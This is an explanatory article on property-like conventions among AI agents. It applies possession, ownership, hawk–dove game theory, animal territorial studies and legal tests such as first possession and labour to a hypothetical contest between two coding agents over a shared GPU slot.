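# Property-like conventions and resource rights among AI agents

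## Possession, ownership and the resources that AI agents use

Property-like conventions among AI agents are shared patterns of behaviour in which agents leave a resource to the agent that already holds it, because each does better by following the pattern as long as the others do. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps with some independence, such as writing and testing software, booking travel or trading on a market. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents use computing capacity, money and other resources that several of them may want at once. People settle such conflicts through custom, contract and law, and many animals settle them without law. Research on how agents might settle them draws on economics, legal theory and the game theory of animal contests. It also matters for AI safety, because an agent that respects the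 holdings of other agents may not respect those of people.

In a hypothetical case, a bank and a game studio rent computing capacity from the same cloud provider, and each has a coding agent. The bank's agent is ready to test a fraud-detection model it has rewritten, and the studio's agent has to check a new build of a game before the evening. Both jobs need a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI and graphics. The customers' shared pool has one free GPU slot, from two o'clock to three. Either job would fill the chip's memory, so if both agents launch, both jobs crash. Neither agent takes instructions from the other, and nobody at either firm is watching.

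If both agents had worked for the bank, the bank could have ranked the two jobs. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) emphasize this difference in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on one piece of software have different tasks but share a goal, whereas agents pursuing their own or their users' objectives can work against one another. When such objectives conflict over something scarce, Lee and colleagues suggest that the platform could cap what each agent may take or run a priority queue. Cloud providers already use schedulers, programs that assign jobs to machines, and a good one would settle the conflict over the GPU slot before either firm noticed it. But a scheduler's rules may not cover every case, and agents can learn to exploit them. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking protocol that works among a few agents may fail among many,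 as some learn to get in first by flooding the channel with messages.

### What agents need, and which of it is scarce

An agent needs resources whether or not it is greedy or wants to survive. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that any agent with goals needs resources to reach them, and that agents need compute (processing capacity) to run. They also count permissions as resources, because an agent with permission to pass through a gate can do things that an agent without that permission cannot.

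Economists classify resources by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A resource is rival if one user's use makes it unavailable to another, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it with reasonable effort. The table applies both tests to the resources that agents use most often. One of these is a quota on an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program requests services from another. The quota limits how many requests an account may make in a given period.

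| Resource | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Yes, once the chip is full; an idle hour is lost for good | Yes, through logins and the scheduler |
| API quota | Yes, among agents that draw on the same allowance | Yes, through the account's credentials |
| Storage | Yes, as the disk fills up | Yes, through file permissions |
| Money | Yes | Yes, through control of the account or wallet |
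| Data | No | Only until somebody passes on a copy |

The resources in the table are rival for different reasons. A GPU hour is rival because the chip has limited capacity. A quota is often rival only because the provider set a limit, and the provider can end a dispute over it by raising that limit, as long as the machines behind the API have spare capacity. Data is the exception, since two agents can use the same file at once and neither has less of it.

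Much of what an agent brings to a task can be copied, as data can, because it is software. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, points out that copying an agent's skill does not end scarcity, because compute, time, access and verification may all remain rival. In an illustrative simulation, sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software face sixty-four tasks with four compute slots to run them on. Copying doubles the supply of skill, but the number of slots stays the same. If anything, easy copying increases competition for GPU slots, since a principal who can start a hundred agents needs somewhere to run them all.

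### Possession and property

Suppose the studio's agent launches its job first. The agent now has possession of the slot on the chip, meaning that it actually controls the slot, whether or not anyone recognises a right to it. At ten past two a network fault kills the job, and the bank's agent sees that the slot is empty. It could take the slot at once. If it waits while the studio's agent restarts, then the studio's agent had more than possession. It had a claim that others recognised and that survived the loss of physical control, which is what property is.

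The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) argues in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights* that much of economics confuses possession with ownership. He criticizes the field's founding definitions. Armen Alchian defined property rights partly by the probability that a person's decision about a resource will determine its use, and Yoram Barzel defined them by the value a person expects from consuming the resource, directly or through exchange. Hodgson points out that under such definitions, a thief who keeps the loot acquires a substantial property right in it. He says that Douglas Allen's definition, the ability to exercise a choice freely, "would apply to robots or any living species". Hodgson makes the same objection to evolutionary accounts such as Herbert Gintis's, which explained the origin of property with evidence such as deference to whoever already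 occupies a territory. Hodgson accepts that possessive instincts probably evolved, but argues that this does not explain property.

Hodgson reserves the word "property" for rights that a legitimate legal authority grants and enforces, so an exchange of property has at least three parties, including the state. In answer to the objection that this is only a dispute about words, he points to real differences in behaviour that the words hide. An owner can pledge property as security for a loan, which mere control does not allow. People also obey the law for reasons other than fear. He cites Tom Tyler's survey of several hundred Chicago residents, which indicated that calculations of risk and reward had relatively little effect on whether people complied, and that their sense of obligation mattered more.

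The complaint about the thief applies fully to agents. A definition that makes the current occupant of a chip its owner cannot describe what the bank's agent does when it waits. The insistence on a state is harder to accept, because it settles by definition whether agents could come to recognise one another's claims without a court, which should be an open question. Defining ownership as a claim that others recognise and that survives loss of control would be stricter than Barzel's definition and looser than Hodgson's. Hodgson's evidence about motives comes from human beings and should not be assumed to hold for software.

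### The parts of ownership

Ownership consists of several rights. Hodgson lists the main ones, which go back to Roman law: the right to use a thing, to take the returns from it, to alter it, to pledge it for a loan and to sell it. A lease may give someone the right to use a thing but not to sell it. For the resources in the table, the rights to use, to exclude others and to transfer matter most. A resource right is a recognised permission to do one or more of these three things.

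An API key gives its holder only limited control. The key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests so that the provider can tell whose account they belong to. Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *Delegation Rights* that the platform defines what the holder can use the key for, including which functions it reaches, how fast requests may arrive, which data come back and on what terms. The holder has little power to exclude others, because keeping the string secret does not stop the provider from issuing more keys. The string is easy to copy, but a copy passes on access and not necessarily any right to it. Someone who steals a key is in the position of Barzel's thief until the provider cancels it.

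A quota can give its holder even fewer rights. A provider that sets a limit of a thousand requests a minute may serve fewer when demand is high, and the quota doesn't exclude other users unless the provider sets capacity aside. A reserved GPU slot gives its holder both the right to use the GPU and the right to exclude others for one hour. Whether the bank could sell its hour to the studio depends on the contract with the provider.

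Zhang and Xu identify a further right, which they call a delegation right. It is the power to decide whether a person may have an agent do what that person is allowed to do inside an account, and it mattered little when account holders did everything themselves. Zhang and Xu model three ways of assigning it. If the platform may refuse all agents, users and developers invest too little in automation because the platform can shut them out after they have invested. If users may always delegate, agent developers neglect risks to other people. A rule that protects only agents meeting a verifiable safety standard can do better than both, though Zhang and Xu offer their simulations as illustrations, not as estimates of any real dispute.

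A log of which program ran on which chip can leave open who owned the program, who owed the work and who was due the money. Gurney's simulation shows this by running copied planning software under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy is a new supplier that owns its skill and collects its own pay. Under the second, the original owner licenses the copy and takes the payment, while a temporary program with no account does the work and disappears. Under the third, the copy is a successor that inherits its source's commitments but not its bank balance. All 64 tasks ran identically under each set of rules, with the same routes and completion times, but the first and third ended with 40 economic participants and the second with 24. Every task succeeded, so the simulation does not show which rules would cope best with failure.

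### Agents as users of other people's resources

AI agents legally own nothing as of late 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system has legal personhood, the status that allows an entity to hold property, make contracts and sue. The nearest exceptions are decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on blockchain software. The Marshall Islands and Wyoming give some of them legal recognition, but not any autonomous system inside them. Courts and tribunals attribute an AI system's actions to a person or a company. When Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, a Canadian tribunal called this "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

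In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI systems personhood or related kinds of status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee to the list. Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending in June 2026, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, and any such assets would belong to the person responsible for the system, according to an analysis published by the Ohio Legislature. Delaware, by contrast, has a proposal for companies that an AI agent would run and that could hold property at the agent's direction. Stan (2026) described the proposal in July in *Delaware AIC*, and the state was still considering it in November, when Quinn (2026) reported on it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

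Agents have access to resources through their principals' accounts, credentials and wallets. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most organisations treat an agent like any other background program, and developers give it long-lived credentials with standing permissions that nobody reviews. The same work recommends granting narrower access through a digital token that names the principal, the task, the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example in which Alice, the accountable owner of an agent, lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent can move the money during that period but never owns it.

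Payment systems follow the same pattern. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants check an agent's identity. A shared budget raises the same problem as the GPU slot, and the protocol that *Provable Authority* proposes solves it in software by setting aside part of the principal's spending limit before releasing a single-use credential, so that two simultaneous payments cannot both rely on the same money.

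Matters are less orderly between firms. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts because there is no agreed way to verify an agent or to say who is liable when it makes a mistake. They also quote Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the AI developer tells investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions bind its user. So if the two coding agents made a deal over the slot, neither the bank nor the studio could be sure that it had a contract.

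### Conventions and Nash equilibrium

The provider owns the GPU, and the bank and the studio have contractual rights to use the pool. But if the contracts don't specify who goes first, the two agents can't work out from these rights what to do at two o'clock. A convention could settle it. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, and because it does best by following it while they do.

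Game theorists express the second half of that definition as a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a combination of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. In a simpler version of the case, the chip is free for two hours, from two until four, and each agent picks one hour. The early hour is worth 3 to either agent and the late hour is worth 2. If both pick the same hour, both jobs crash and each agent gets 0.

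Suppose the bank's agent takes the early hour and the studio's agent takes the late one. The studio's agent would prefer the early hour, but if it alone switched, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The bank's agent would also lose by switching alone. The arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which the studio's agent goes first. It is not an equilibrium for both agents to pick the early hour, since either could gain 2 by moving to the late hour.

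With two equally stable outcomes, the agents need some way to settle on the same one. Without it, they may pick at random. If each picks the early hour with odds of three in five, neither can gain by changing its odds, but the jobs collide 52 per cent of the time and each agent averages 1.2. A rule such as "the lower job number goes first" gives one agent 3 and the other 2. Even an agent that always goes second does better than it would with no rule, so neither needs outside enforcement to comply. A stable rule can still be unfair, since "the bank always goes first" would hold just as well.

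Language-model agents can arrive at conventions without central direction. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and others in which a population of agents did so, though the agents had only two conventions to choose from and were otherwise alike. Lee and colleagues also judge that full agent societies, in which large numbers of autonomous agents pursue separate objectives under shared rules, do not yet exist. The evidence for conventions among agents therefore comes from settings simpler than a marketplace.

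Hodgson accepts that games of this kind, like some rules of the road, can be self-enforcing, but he doubts that they are typical. Other forms of order without a state depend on reputation or regular personal contact, and he thinks these work only in small, fairly close-knit communities. The two-hour example is an easy case because both jobs get to run. If only one hour is free, one agent must go without, and if each can either insist or give way, the conflict is closer to what biologists call the hawk–dove game, in which a fight does more harm than the prize is worth.

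## Why it can pay to respect whoever holds a resource first

Suppose the one free GPU hour is worth 60 to the bank's agent and to the studio's agent, and each can insist on it or give way. If both insist, each keeps killing the other's job and relaunching its own until one drops out. The winner gets the hour, and the other agent loses 100 in corrupted data and wasted work. If only one insists, it gets the hour without a fight. If both give way, the scheduler picks one at random.

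*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analysed contests between animals with payoffs of this form. A hawk is a contestant that always insists, and a dove is one that always gives way. The table gives the average payoff to the agent on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −20 | 60 |
| Dove | 0 | 30 |

Two hawks have even chances, so each gains 60 half the time and loses 100 half the time, which averages −20.

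Suppose, to begin with, that the agents cannot tell which of them came first. A population of doves would not last, because a single hawk among them would earn 60 per contest instead of 30. A population of hawks would not last either, because a single dove would earn 0 instead of −20. If opponents insist with probability p, insisting earns −20p + 60(1 − p) on average and giving way earns 30(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.6, which is the value of the slot (60) divided by the penalty for losing a fight (100). Each agent then earns 12 on average, compared with 30 if a coin toss decided who got the slot. Both agents insist in 36 per cent of contests and the loser of each fight loses 100, so fighting removes an average of 36 of the slot's 60 and leaves 24 for the two agents to share.

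### The bourgeois convention

If both agents can see which of them already holds the slot on the chip, each can follow the rule "fight if you hold the slot, give way if you do not", which biologists call the bourgeois convention. When everybody follows it, nobody fights. An agent that holds the slot in half of its contests gets 60 in those and nothing in the others, an average of 30.

A lone hawk among such agents also earns 60 when it holds the slot. When it is the newcomer, the holder fights back and the hawk averages −20, so its overall average is 20. A lone dove earns nothing as a newcomer. When it holds the slot, neither it nor the newcomer fights, and the random draw between them is worth 30 to the dove. Its overall average is 15. An agent therefore doesn't gain by dropping the rule to play either hawk or dove.

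The derivation does not assume that the holder is stronger or wants the slot more. Maynard Smith and Parker use the term "uncorrelated asymmetry" for a difference between contestants that is unrelated to their strength or to how much they value the resource, such as one having discovered it first. They doubt that any real asymmetry is completely uncorrelated, but argue that animals could settle a contest by convention even if differences in strength or value were too small to explain the result.

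A human version of this argument came before the biologists' one. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), who also tested the game on people in a laboratory, note in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* that the game closely resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century account of property as a convention. They credit the economist Robert Sugden with showing that the biologists' argument still works if utility replaces reproductive success and learning replaces natural selection. This substitution makes the argument relevant to software, since agents can adjust their behaviour after a contest, and developers tend to keep the versions that do well.

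### Evolutionary stability

Maynard Smith and Parker asked which behaviour would persist once it had become common. They call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread in a population that follows it. This holds if the common strategy does better against itself than the alternative does against the common strategy. It also holds if the two do equally well against the common strategy, but the common strategy does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. The extra condition for ties makes evolutionary stability a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium.

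The bourgeois convention passes in the first way, because it earns 30 against itself, while a hawk earns only 20 against it and a dove 15. The mixed strategy of fighting with probability 0.6 earns 12 against itself, and every alternative also earns exactly 12 against it. If the agents cannot see who holds the slot, the mixture passes on the tie-break. Against a hawk, for example, it averages −12, while a second hawk would average −20.

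Once agents can see who holds a resource, the mixture is no longer stable. A rare agent following the bourgeois convention still earns 12 against the randomising majority. Against a bourgeois agent, however, another bourgeois agent earns 30, while a randomising agent earns only 18. A few agents that respect holders can therefore spread through a population that ignores possession, provided they sometimes meet one another.

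### Correlated equilibrium

In this game, possession is a signal that both agents can see. This arrangement is a case of correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a device randomly draws a combination of actions and shows each player its own action. No player can gain by choosing a different action, given what it can infer from its assigned action about what the others will do.

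In the GPU game, an agent assigned to insist can infer that the other will give way, so it gets 60 by insisting and would average 30 if it also gave way. An agent assigned to give way gets 0 by doing so and −20 by fighting. Any public signal that picks one agent can assign these roles, such as a coin toss by the scheduler or the lower job number. Possession has the practical advantage that nobody needs to build a signal, as long as both agents can see what is running on the chip.

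If the signal favours the bank's agent nine times in ten, that agent averages 54 and the studio's agent averages 6. Even so, the studio's agent does better to comply each time it has to give way. The slot is worth only 60, so no signal can raise the two agents' combined earnings above the 60 they already get under the bourgeois convention.

### The opposite rule

The same reasoning supports a seemingly absurd rule, in which the holder always gives way and the newcomer always insists. Biologists call this rule anti-bourgeois, or paradoxical. Nobody fights, and each agent again averages 30 if it is the newcomer half the time. A lone hawk earns 20 and a lone dove 15, as before, while a lone agent that defends what it holds and defers to other holders earns only 5. In the basic model, the anti-bourgeois rule is therefore as stable as the bourgeois convention.

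In the mathematics of the hawk–dove game, the labels "holder" and "newcomer" only tell the two agents apart. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, point out that "the player facing the sun gives way" would settle contests just as well. The game therefore explains why agents might use some convention, but not why that convention should favour whoever is already there.

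Maynard Smith's own answer, in 1982, was that animals following the opposite rule, under which holders give way to newcomers, would be displaced too often to breed. In the GPU case, if a new agent arrives every ten minutes and each job needs an uninterrupted hour, no job ever finishes. The rule is wasteful here but can still be stable, because an agent that defended its slot would have to fight every newcomer in turn while the others went on swapping. Kokko and colleagues included this swapping in a model and found that the opposite rule was still stable wherever complete respect for holders was. Jobs that save their progress every few minutes lose little work when they are displaced.

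**The holder's higher valuation.** Holders may value the resource more than newcomers do. Suppose the holder values the slot at 90 while the newcomer still values it at 60. The opposite rule survives, because a holder facing a determined newcomer would average −5 by fighting and gets 0 by yielding, but it becomes harder for a population to reach. In a population that ignores who holds the slot, agents would now fight with probability 0.75 and earn 9.4 on average. A rare agent following the bourgeois convention would earn 13.1 among them, and one following the opposite rule only 5.6. If the holder's valuation rises above 100, the holder does better by fighting whatever the newcomer does, and the opposite rule can no longer survive. Maynard Smith and Parker reached a similar result for contests of endurance. They found that a population that began by ignoring the difference in value could evolve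 the common-sense rule but not the paradoxical one.

People seem to value things more once they have them. This is the endowment effect, usually defined as the tendency to demand much more for giving up an object than one would spend to acquire it (Oechssler, 2003). Vanderbilt University (2012) reported that Sarah Brosnan and Owen Jones had also found the effect in chimpanzees. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, modelled it as respect for private property without legal institutions. On this account, the holder would lose more by giving the object up than the intruder would gain by taking it, so the holder fights harder and the intruder has reason to leave.

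Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, object that the incumbent and the intruder make equal efforts in Gintis's model, though an endowment effect should make their efforts differ. They also note that Gintis's later argument for the bourgeois rule compares whole groups, with the better-off groups winning out when resources are scarce. In their own model, natural selection acts on how much an individual values an object in each role. Producers of an object come to value it more than interlopers do and fight harder for it, and the opposite rule does not arise. For mere possession, the model must also assume that the possessor starts with some advantage in keeping the object, which is plausible but assumes part of what the model is meant to explain.

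The endowment effect may also have evolved for other reasons. Oechssler attributes it to bargaining, where reluctance to part with an object gets a better price. Carmichael and MacLeod (1998), in *Fair Territory*, also derive it from a model in which better bargainers take over the population. These explanations are not evidence about software, but an agent can have a more ordinary reason to value what it holds, which Fabbri and colleagues describe for animals as settlement costs. If the studio's agent has already loaded its files into the chip's memory, it would have to load them again elsewhere if evicted. The bank's agent has to load its files whichever slot it gets.

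**Uncertainty about who holds the resource.** An occupant may leave for a while and return to find another in its place. Fabbri and colleagues report that bourgeois behaviour is more likely to evolve in models with this sort of confusion. In the GPU game the same confusion can have the opposite effect, so the advantage must come from other assumptions in those models. If both agents believe they are the holder in one contest out of ten, followers of the bourgeois convention fight in those contests and their average falls from 30 to 25. Followers of the opposite rule both give way and still average 30. The ranking flips if the usual mistake is for both to think they are newcomers.

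The basic game treats the value of a territory and the harm from a fight as fixed numbers. Kokko and colleagues let both depend on how the population behaves. In their model, owners breed, while animals without a territory, called floaters, search for vacancies or challenge owners. Fights can kill the loser. When floaters fight more, more of them die, so the survivors wait less time for a vacancy and waiting becomes the better choice. With fewer floaters, a territory also attracts fewer challenges, which gives its owner more reason to defend it. Owners and floaters, whose roles are interchangeable in the basic game, therefore have different incentives to fight.

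The opposite rule remains stable in this model, but populations rarely reach it. Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of conditions and started each population with everybody fighting. In 592 cases the population evolved complete or partial respect for owners, in 398 it went on fighting, and in 10 it reached the opposite rule. In those ten cases, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which seems unlikely in a real species. Adding differences in strength changed the results only moderately. In one example, floaters challenged owners in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals were equally strong and in about 23 per cent when they were not, because strong animals had accumulated as owners.

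This explanation is the most convincing one for animals, but probably the hardest to apply to AI agents, because it relies on losers leaving the competition. An agent that loses a GPU slot can try again a second later, and its principal can start ten more agents.

*Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) describes how an owner can benefit from a reputation for defending a resource, a mechanism to which agents may have better access. In a simple model, an owner should defend a resource only if defending it saves more than the owner loses by doing so. But if intruders can find out how likely a particular owner is to attack, they learn to avoid the aggressive ones, which gives owners another reason to be aggressive. Defence can then evolve even if it never reduces how much a given intruder takes. The model covers resources that owner and thief can split, so it suits a storage quota better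 than a single GPU slot. It also requires intruders to know an owner's record, which a shared log could supply.

### What animals do

The best-known evidence comes from the speckled wood, a butterfly whose males defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Nick Davies studied it in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, through observation and simple removal experiments (Reflections on Papers Past, *Revisiting Davies 1978*, 2018). He took a male away from its patch and released it after another had moved in. The new occupant always beat the former one, according to *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, a University of Maryland lecture slide on the debate. Bergman et al. (2007) report that males compete mostly without contact, circling or hovering near each other until one gives up and the other chases it away.

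Gintis's summary of the study, quoted by Econlib (2013), adds that about 60 per cent of the males held sunspots at any one time, and that contests lasted some ten times as long when both males had reason to think they were the owner. Longer contests are what one would expect if the butterflies were following a bourgeois rule and had received contradictory signals about ownership.

Later work undermined that reading. According to the University of Maryland slide, returning owners in Sweden fought long battles and usually won. In *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004), Kemp and Wiklund concluded that residency was not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their experiments suggested that residents win because the more aggressive males accumulate as residents. In a later experiment by Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund, summarised on A Bug Blog (2011), time spent in a sunspot also made a male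 more persistent and more likely to win, even if it had previously been the subordinate. According to an Oxford University Press video caption for an animal behaviour textbook, the claim that the resident invariably wins "has now been rejected".

Kokko and colleagues accept the Swedish results but not the conclusion that conventions play little part in nature. Kemp and Wiklund's males began fighting at once, which fits the outcome in Kokko's model where nobody respects ownership and stronger animals have come to hold the territories. The speckled wood may be one of the species without a convention. Even if owners are stronger or more motivated, a convention may still exist, because such an advantage and a convention can reinforce each other.

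Two older cases separate the effect of possession from that of strength more clearly. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons, whose males keep exclusive bonds with females. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. The second male then entered the enclosure and avoided a conflict. When Kummer later repeated the test with another female and the males' roles reversed, the other male deferred. If strength had decided the matter, the same male should have won both times.

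Maynard Smith and Parker learned of the other case through a personal communication from a researcher named Gilbert. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, and a newcomer normally retreats after a brief challenge. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in darkness on its day off, and then released them together. They fought a long, damaging contest. Their situation resembles a double booking of the GPU slot, where both agents hold what looks like a valid reservation.

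Surveys across species have found many that respect the holder and very few that follow the opposite rule. Fabbri and colleagues say that Kokko's team reviewed 100 papers and found 84 species that follow the bourgeois convention and one that follows the opposite rule. The main text of Kokko's article mentions two species in which intruders systematically win: a social spider, though it notes that this case is disputed, and the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity.

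The totals are weaker evidence of why holders win. Most studies record who won a fight and leave out encounters in which the intruder never started one. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that excluded the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder simply retreated. Such exclusions hide respect for ownership. Other observations can exaggerate it, because an animal that looks into a territory, finds it occupied and moves on may never have intended to fight. The surveys also cover only species that defend something. Strassmann and Queller (2014), in *Privatization and property in biology*, consider property rarer in animals than in humans, partly because it has to be durable and defensible to be worth having, and partly because animals have no institutions to secure it.

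Animals that meet repeatedly can also avoid fights by remembering who beat whom. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulated repeated contests between the same two animals, without including ownership. Dominance, in which one animal regularly yields to the other, was stable in most conditions. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the rivals were closely matched. When the animals did not know their relative strength, the most successful strategies were to fight for a limited period and then settle into a fixed relationship. AI agents that share a chip every day could develop a similar ranking, in which the agent with faster software or broader permissions gets the slot whether or not it was there first.

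### The desperado effect

Under the bourgeois convention, an agent averages 30 only if it is the holder in half of its contests. If the studio's agent is slower to start and always finds the slot taken, respecting the holder earns it nothing. With the penalty for losing fixed at 100, it should still give way, because fighting would average −20.

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) argued that the harm from losing a fight does not stay fixed. For an animal, this harm is the difference between the offspring it could have expected after retreating and those it can expect after losing. If only territory holders breed, territories last a long time and vacancies are rare, an animal that keeps retreating will probably have no offspring, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even if it dies. Respect for ownership also makes a territory more valuable, since whoever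 wins it can expect to keep it. Both changes undermine the bourgeois convention, which depends on animals losing more from defeat than they gain from victory. Grafen calls the result the desperado effect.

The same effect appears in the GPU example if the loss of 100 consists entirely of future slots. Suppose the provider suspends any agent that loses a fight. Suspension is a serious loss for an agent that gets its share of slots, but the studio's agent has no future slots to lose. Even with one chance in ten of winning, it averages 6 by fighting and 0 by giving way. In Grafen's argument the owner is equally ready to fight, because an owner that gives up a lasting territory joins the excluded. Holders may still win most of these fights because they are better fighters, but they have to keep fighting.

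The argument doesn't apply to the speckled wood. Sunspots move and disappear within hours and new ones keep forming, so a male without one now may well have one later, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. Grafen concluded that the bourgeois rule can settle only contests that don't matter much to the animals. Kokko and colleagues reached a weaker version of this conclusion. In their model, fighting without any respect for owners is stable when floaters die quickly, owners live long and chances to find a territory are scarce. Under other conditions, they often found partial respect, in which owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them.

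Grafen's argument applies to any rule that creates permanent losers, which he calls a divisive asymmetry. A rule of deferring to the larger adult is divisive because the smallest adult will always lose. Deferring to the younger animal is also divisive, because old animals can't expect to win later. Deferring to the older animal is not divisive, because young animals can expect to grow old, and one that risks its life in a fight now could lose the chance to win later contests.

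This counts against rules that reward a lasting advantage, such as a faster connection or a reservation that its holder can renew forever. A queue that serves the longest-waiting agent first works like deference to age, because an agent that loses today moves closer to winning. Short reservations and spare capacity elsewhere help for the same reason that sunspots do. An agent that its principal starts for one job and then deletes is harder to deter, because it has no later turn to protect even in a fair queue. A penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's own future, such as a bill or a suspension for its principal, can still deter it, but only if the agent takes its principal's losses into account.

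## What counts as a claim: finding, labour, gift and prior use

An agent that follows the bourgeois convention gives way to the holder, so it has to know who the holder is. Suppose the studio's agent requests the free GPU slot at 1:58, and the bank's agent, unaware of the request, copies its files onto the chip at 1:59. The studio's agent can claim the slot because it requested it first. The bank's agent can claim it because it was first on the chip and has used the same slot every weekday for a year. If each agent relies on the test that favours it, neither will give way at two o'clock, and the convention will not prevent a fight.

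### Where the tests conflict

Under first possession, an unowned resource belongs to whoever takes control of it first. Who owns it can therefore depend on what counts as control. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case from 1805, Post and his hounds were chasing a fox when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court ruled for Pierson, because the chase alone had not given Post possession.

A second test is whether the claimant has worked on the resource. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people come to own what they mix their labour with, at least where enough is left for others. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether he would own the sea if he poured a can of tomato juice into it. An agent that corrects ten entries in a public dataset of ten million has a similarly doubtful claim to the dataset.

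A gift passes on an existing claim, so the recipient normally gets no better claim than the giver had, as with a copied API key.

Accession is ownership through connection to something already owned. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the money that earned it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) compares accession to a magnet and first possession to a race, a contrast he takes from the legal scholar Thomas Merrill.

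These tests often favour different people. If someone makes wine from another person's grapes, labour favours the winemaker and accession favours the owner of the grapes. Fagan reports that the law usually awards such mixed goods to whoever supplied the more valuable input. If the studio's agent trained a model on the bank's data, it would be hard to work out which input was more valuable. Communities also switch tests when a resource becomes more valuable. On quiet streets, parking goes to the first driver to arrive, but when spaces become scarce, towns often reserve them for residents, even though the residents' connection to the street hasn't changed.

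### Whalers' rules

Whalers, working far from any court, had to settle who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and lost and another then killed. Under the "fast-fish, loose-fish" rule, the first ship owned the whale only while a line fastened it to the ship's boat. Under the "iron holds the whale" rule, the first ship's claim survived a broken line as long as the harpoon stayed in the whale and the crew kept up the chase.

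Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, used these customs to argue against the view that only the state can create property rights. He argued that whalers chose rules that made them better off as a group. A rule based on a fastened line is easy to check, which suits slow prey. Sperm whales are fast and fight back, so lines often break, and crews would have less reason to make the dangerous first strike if a broken line cancelled their claim.

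The history may not fit this explanation. According to *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, a study of the British property law of whaling, American crews already followed "iron holds the whale" by the middle of the eighteenth century, when they were hunting bowhead and right whales in the North Atlantic. They took the rule to the sperm whale grounds rather than inventing it there. In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues tested Ellickson's idea in a laboratory and found that two kinds of prey led to two rules of capture only when the participants were also civil-minded. We therefore can't rely on agents to find the most efficient test just because it would benefit them all.

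*Swift v. Gifford*, a whaling dispute that Eswaran and Neary recount, also shows that owners can contest a settlement their agents have reached. The crew of the *Rainbow* harpooned a whale, and the crew of the *Hercules* took it with the harpoon still in it. When the *Rainbow*'s captain objected, the captain of the *Hercules* followed custom and handed the whale over. Swift, who owned the *Hercules*, later sued Gifford, who owned the *Rainbow*, and lost. Eswaran and Neary read the ruling as a reward for the labour of the chase, but it could equally be a first-possession rule in which a lodged harpoon counts as control.

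### Why labour might strengthen a claim

In Eswaran and Neary's model, natural selection sets how much each side values an object, and labour and mere possession have different effects. If an interloper contests a hare that a hunter holds, each gets a share that depends on how hard both fight and on any advantage the hunter has as holder, such as being able to hide or eat the hare.

If the hunter gets the hare by luck and holding it gives no advantage, the hunter and the interloper both come to value it at two-thirds of its worth for survival, and they split it evenly. As the advantage of holding it grows, the hunter's valuation rises towards the hare's full worth and the interloper's falls towards half of it.

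Labour strengthens the hunter's attachment even without such an advantage, because a hunter who values hares more also works harder to catch them. This depends on the hunter using the same valuation in both the hunt and the fight. When Eswaran and Neary let separate valuations evolve for each in their basic model, the hunter's extra attachment disappears, unless producing or holding the hare makes it easier to defend.

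The model also assumes that each side can see how much the other values the prize. Eswaran and Neary defend this assumption for people with evidence that faces and posture reveal anger and fear. An AI agent has no face and can claim to value a slot at any figure, so a log of its work would be better evidence of how much it values the slot.

Eswaran and Neary cite more direct evidence that people respect labour, from experiments in which one person divides money with a passive stranger. When the money is a windfall, people give away about 20 per cent on average. When they have earned it themselves, they give almost nothing, and when the stranger has earned it, they give more.

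### A hawk–dove game with 474 people

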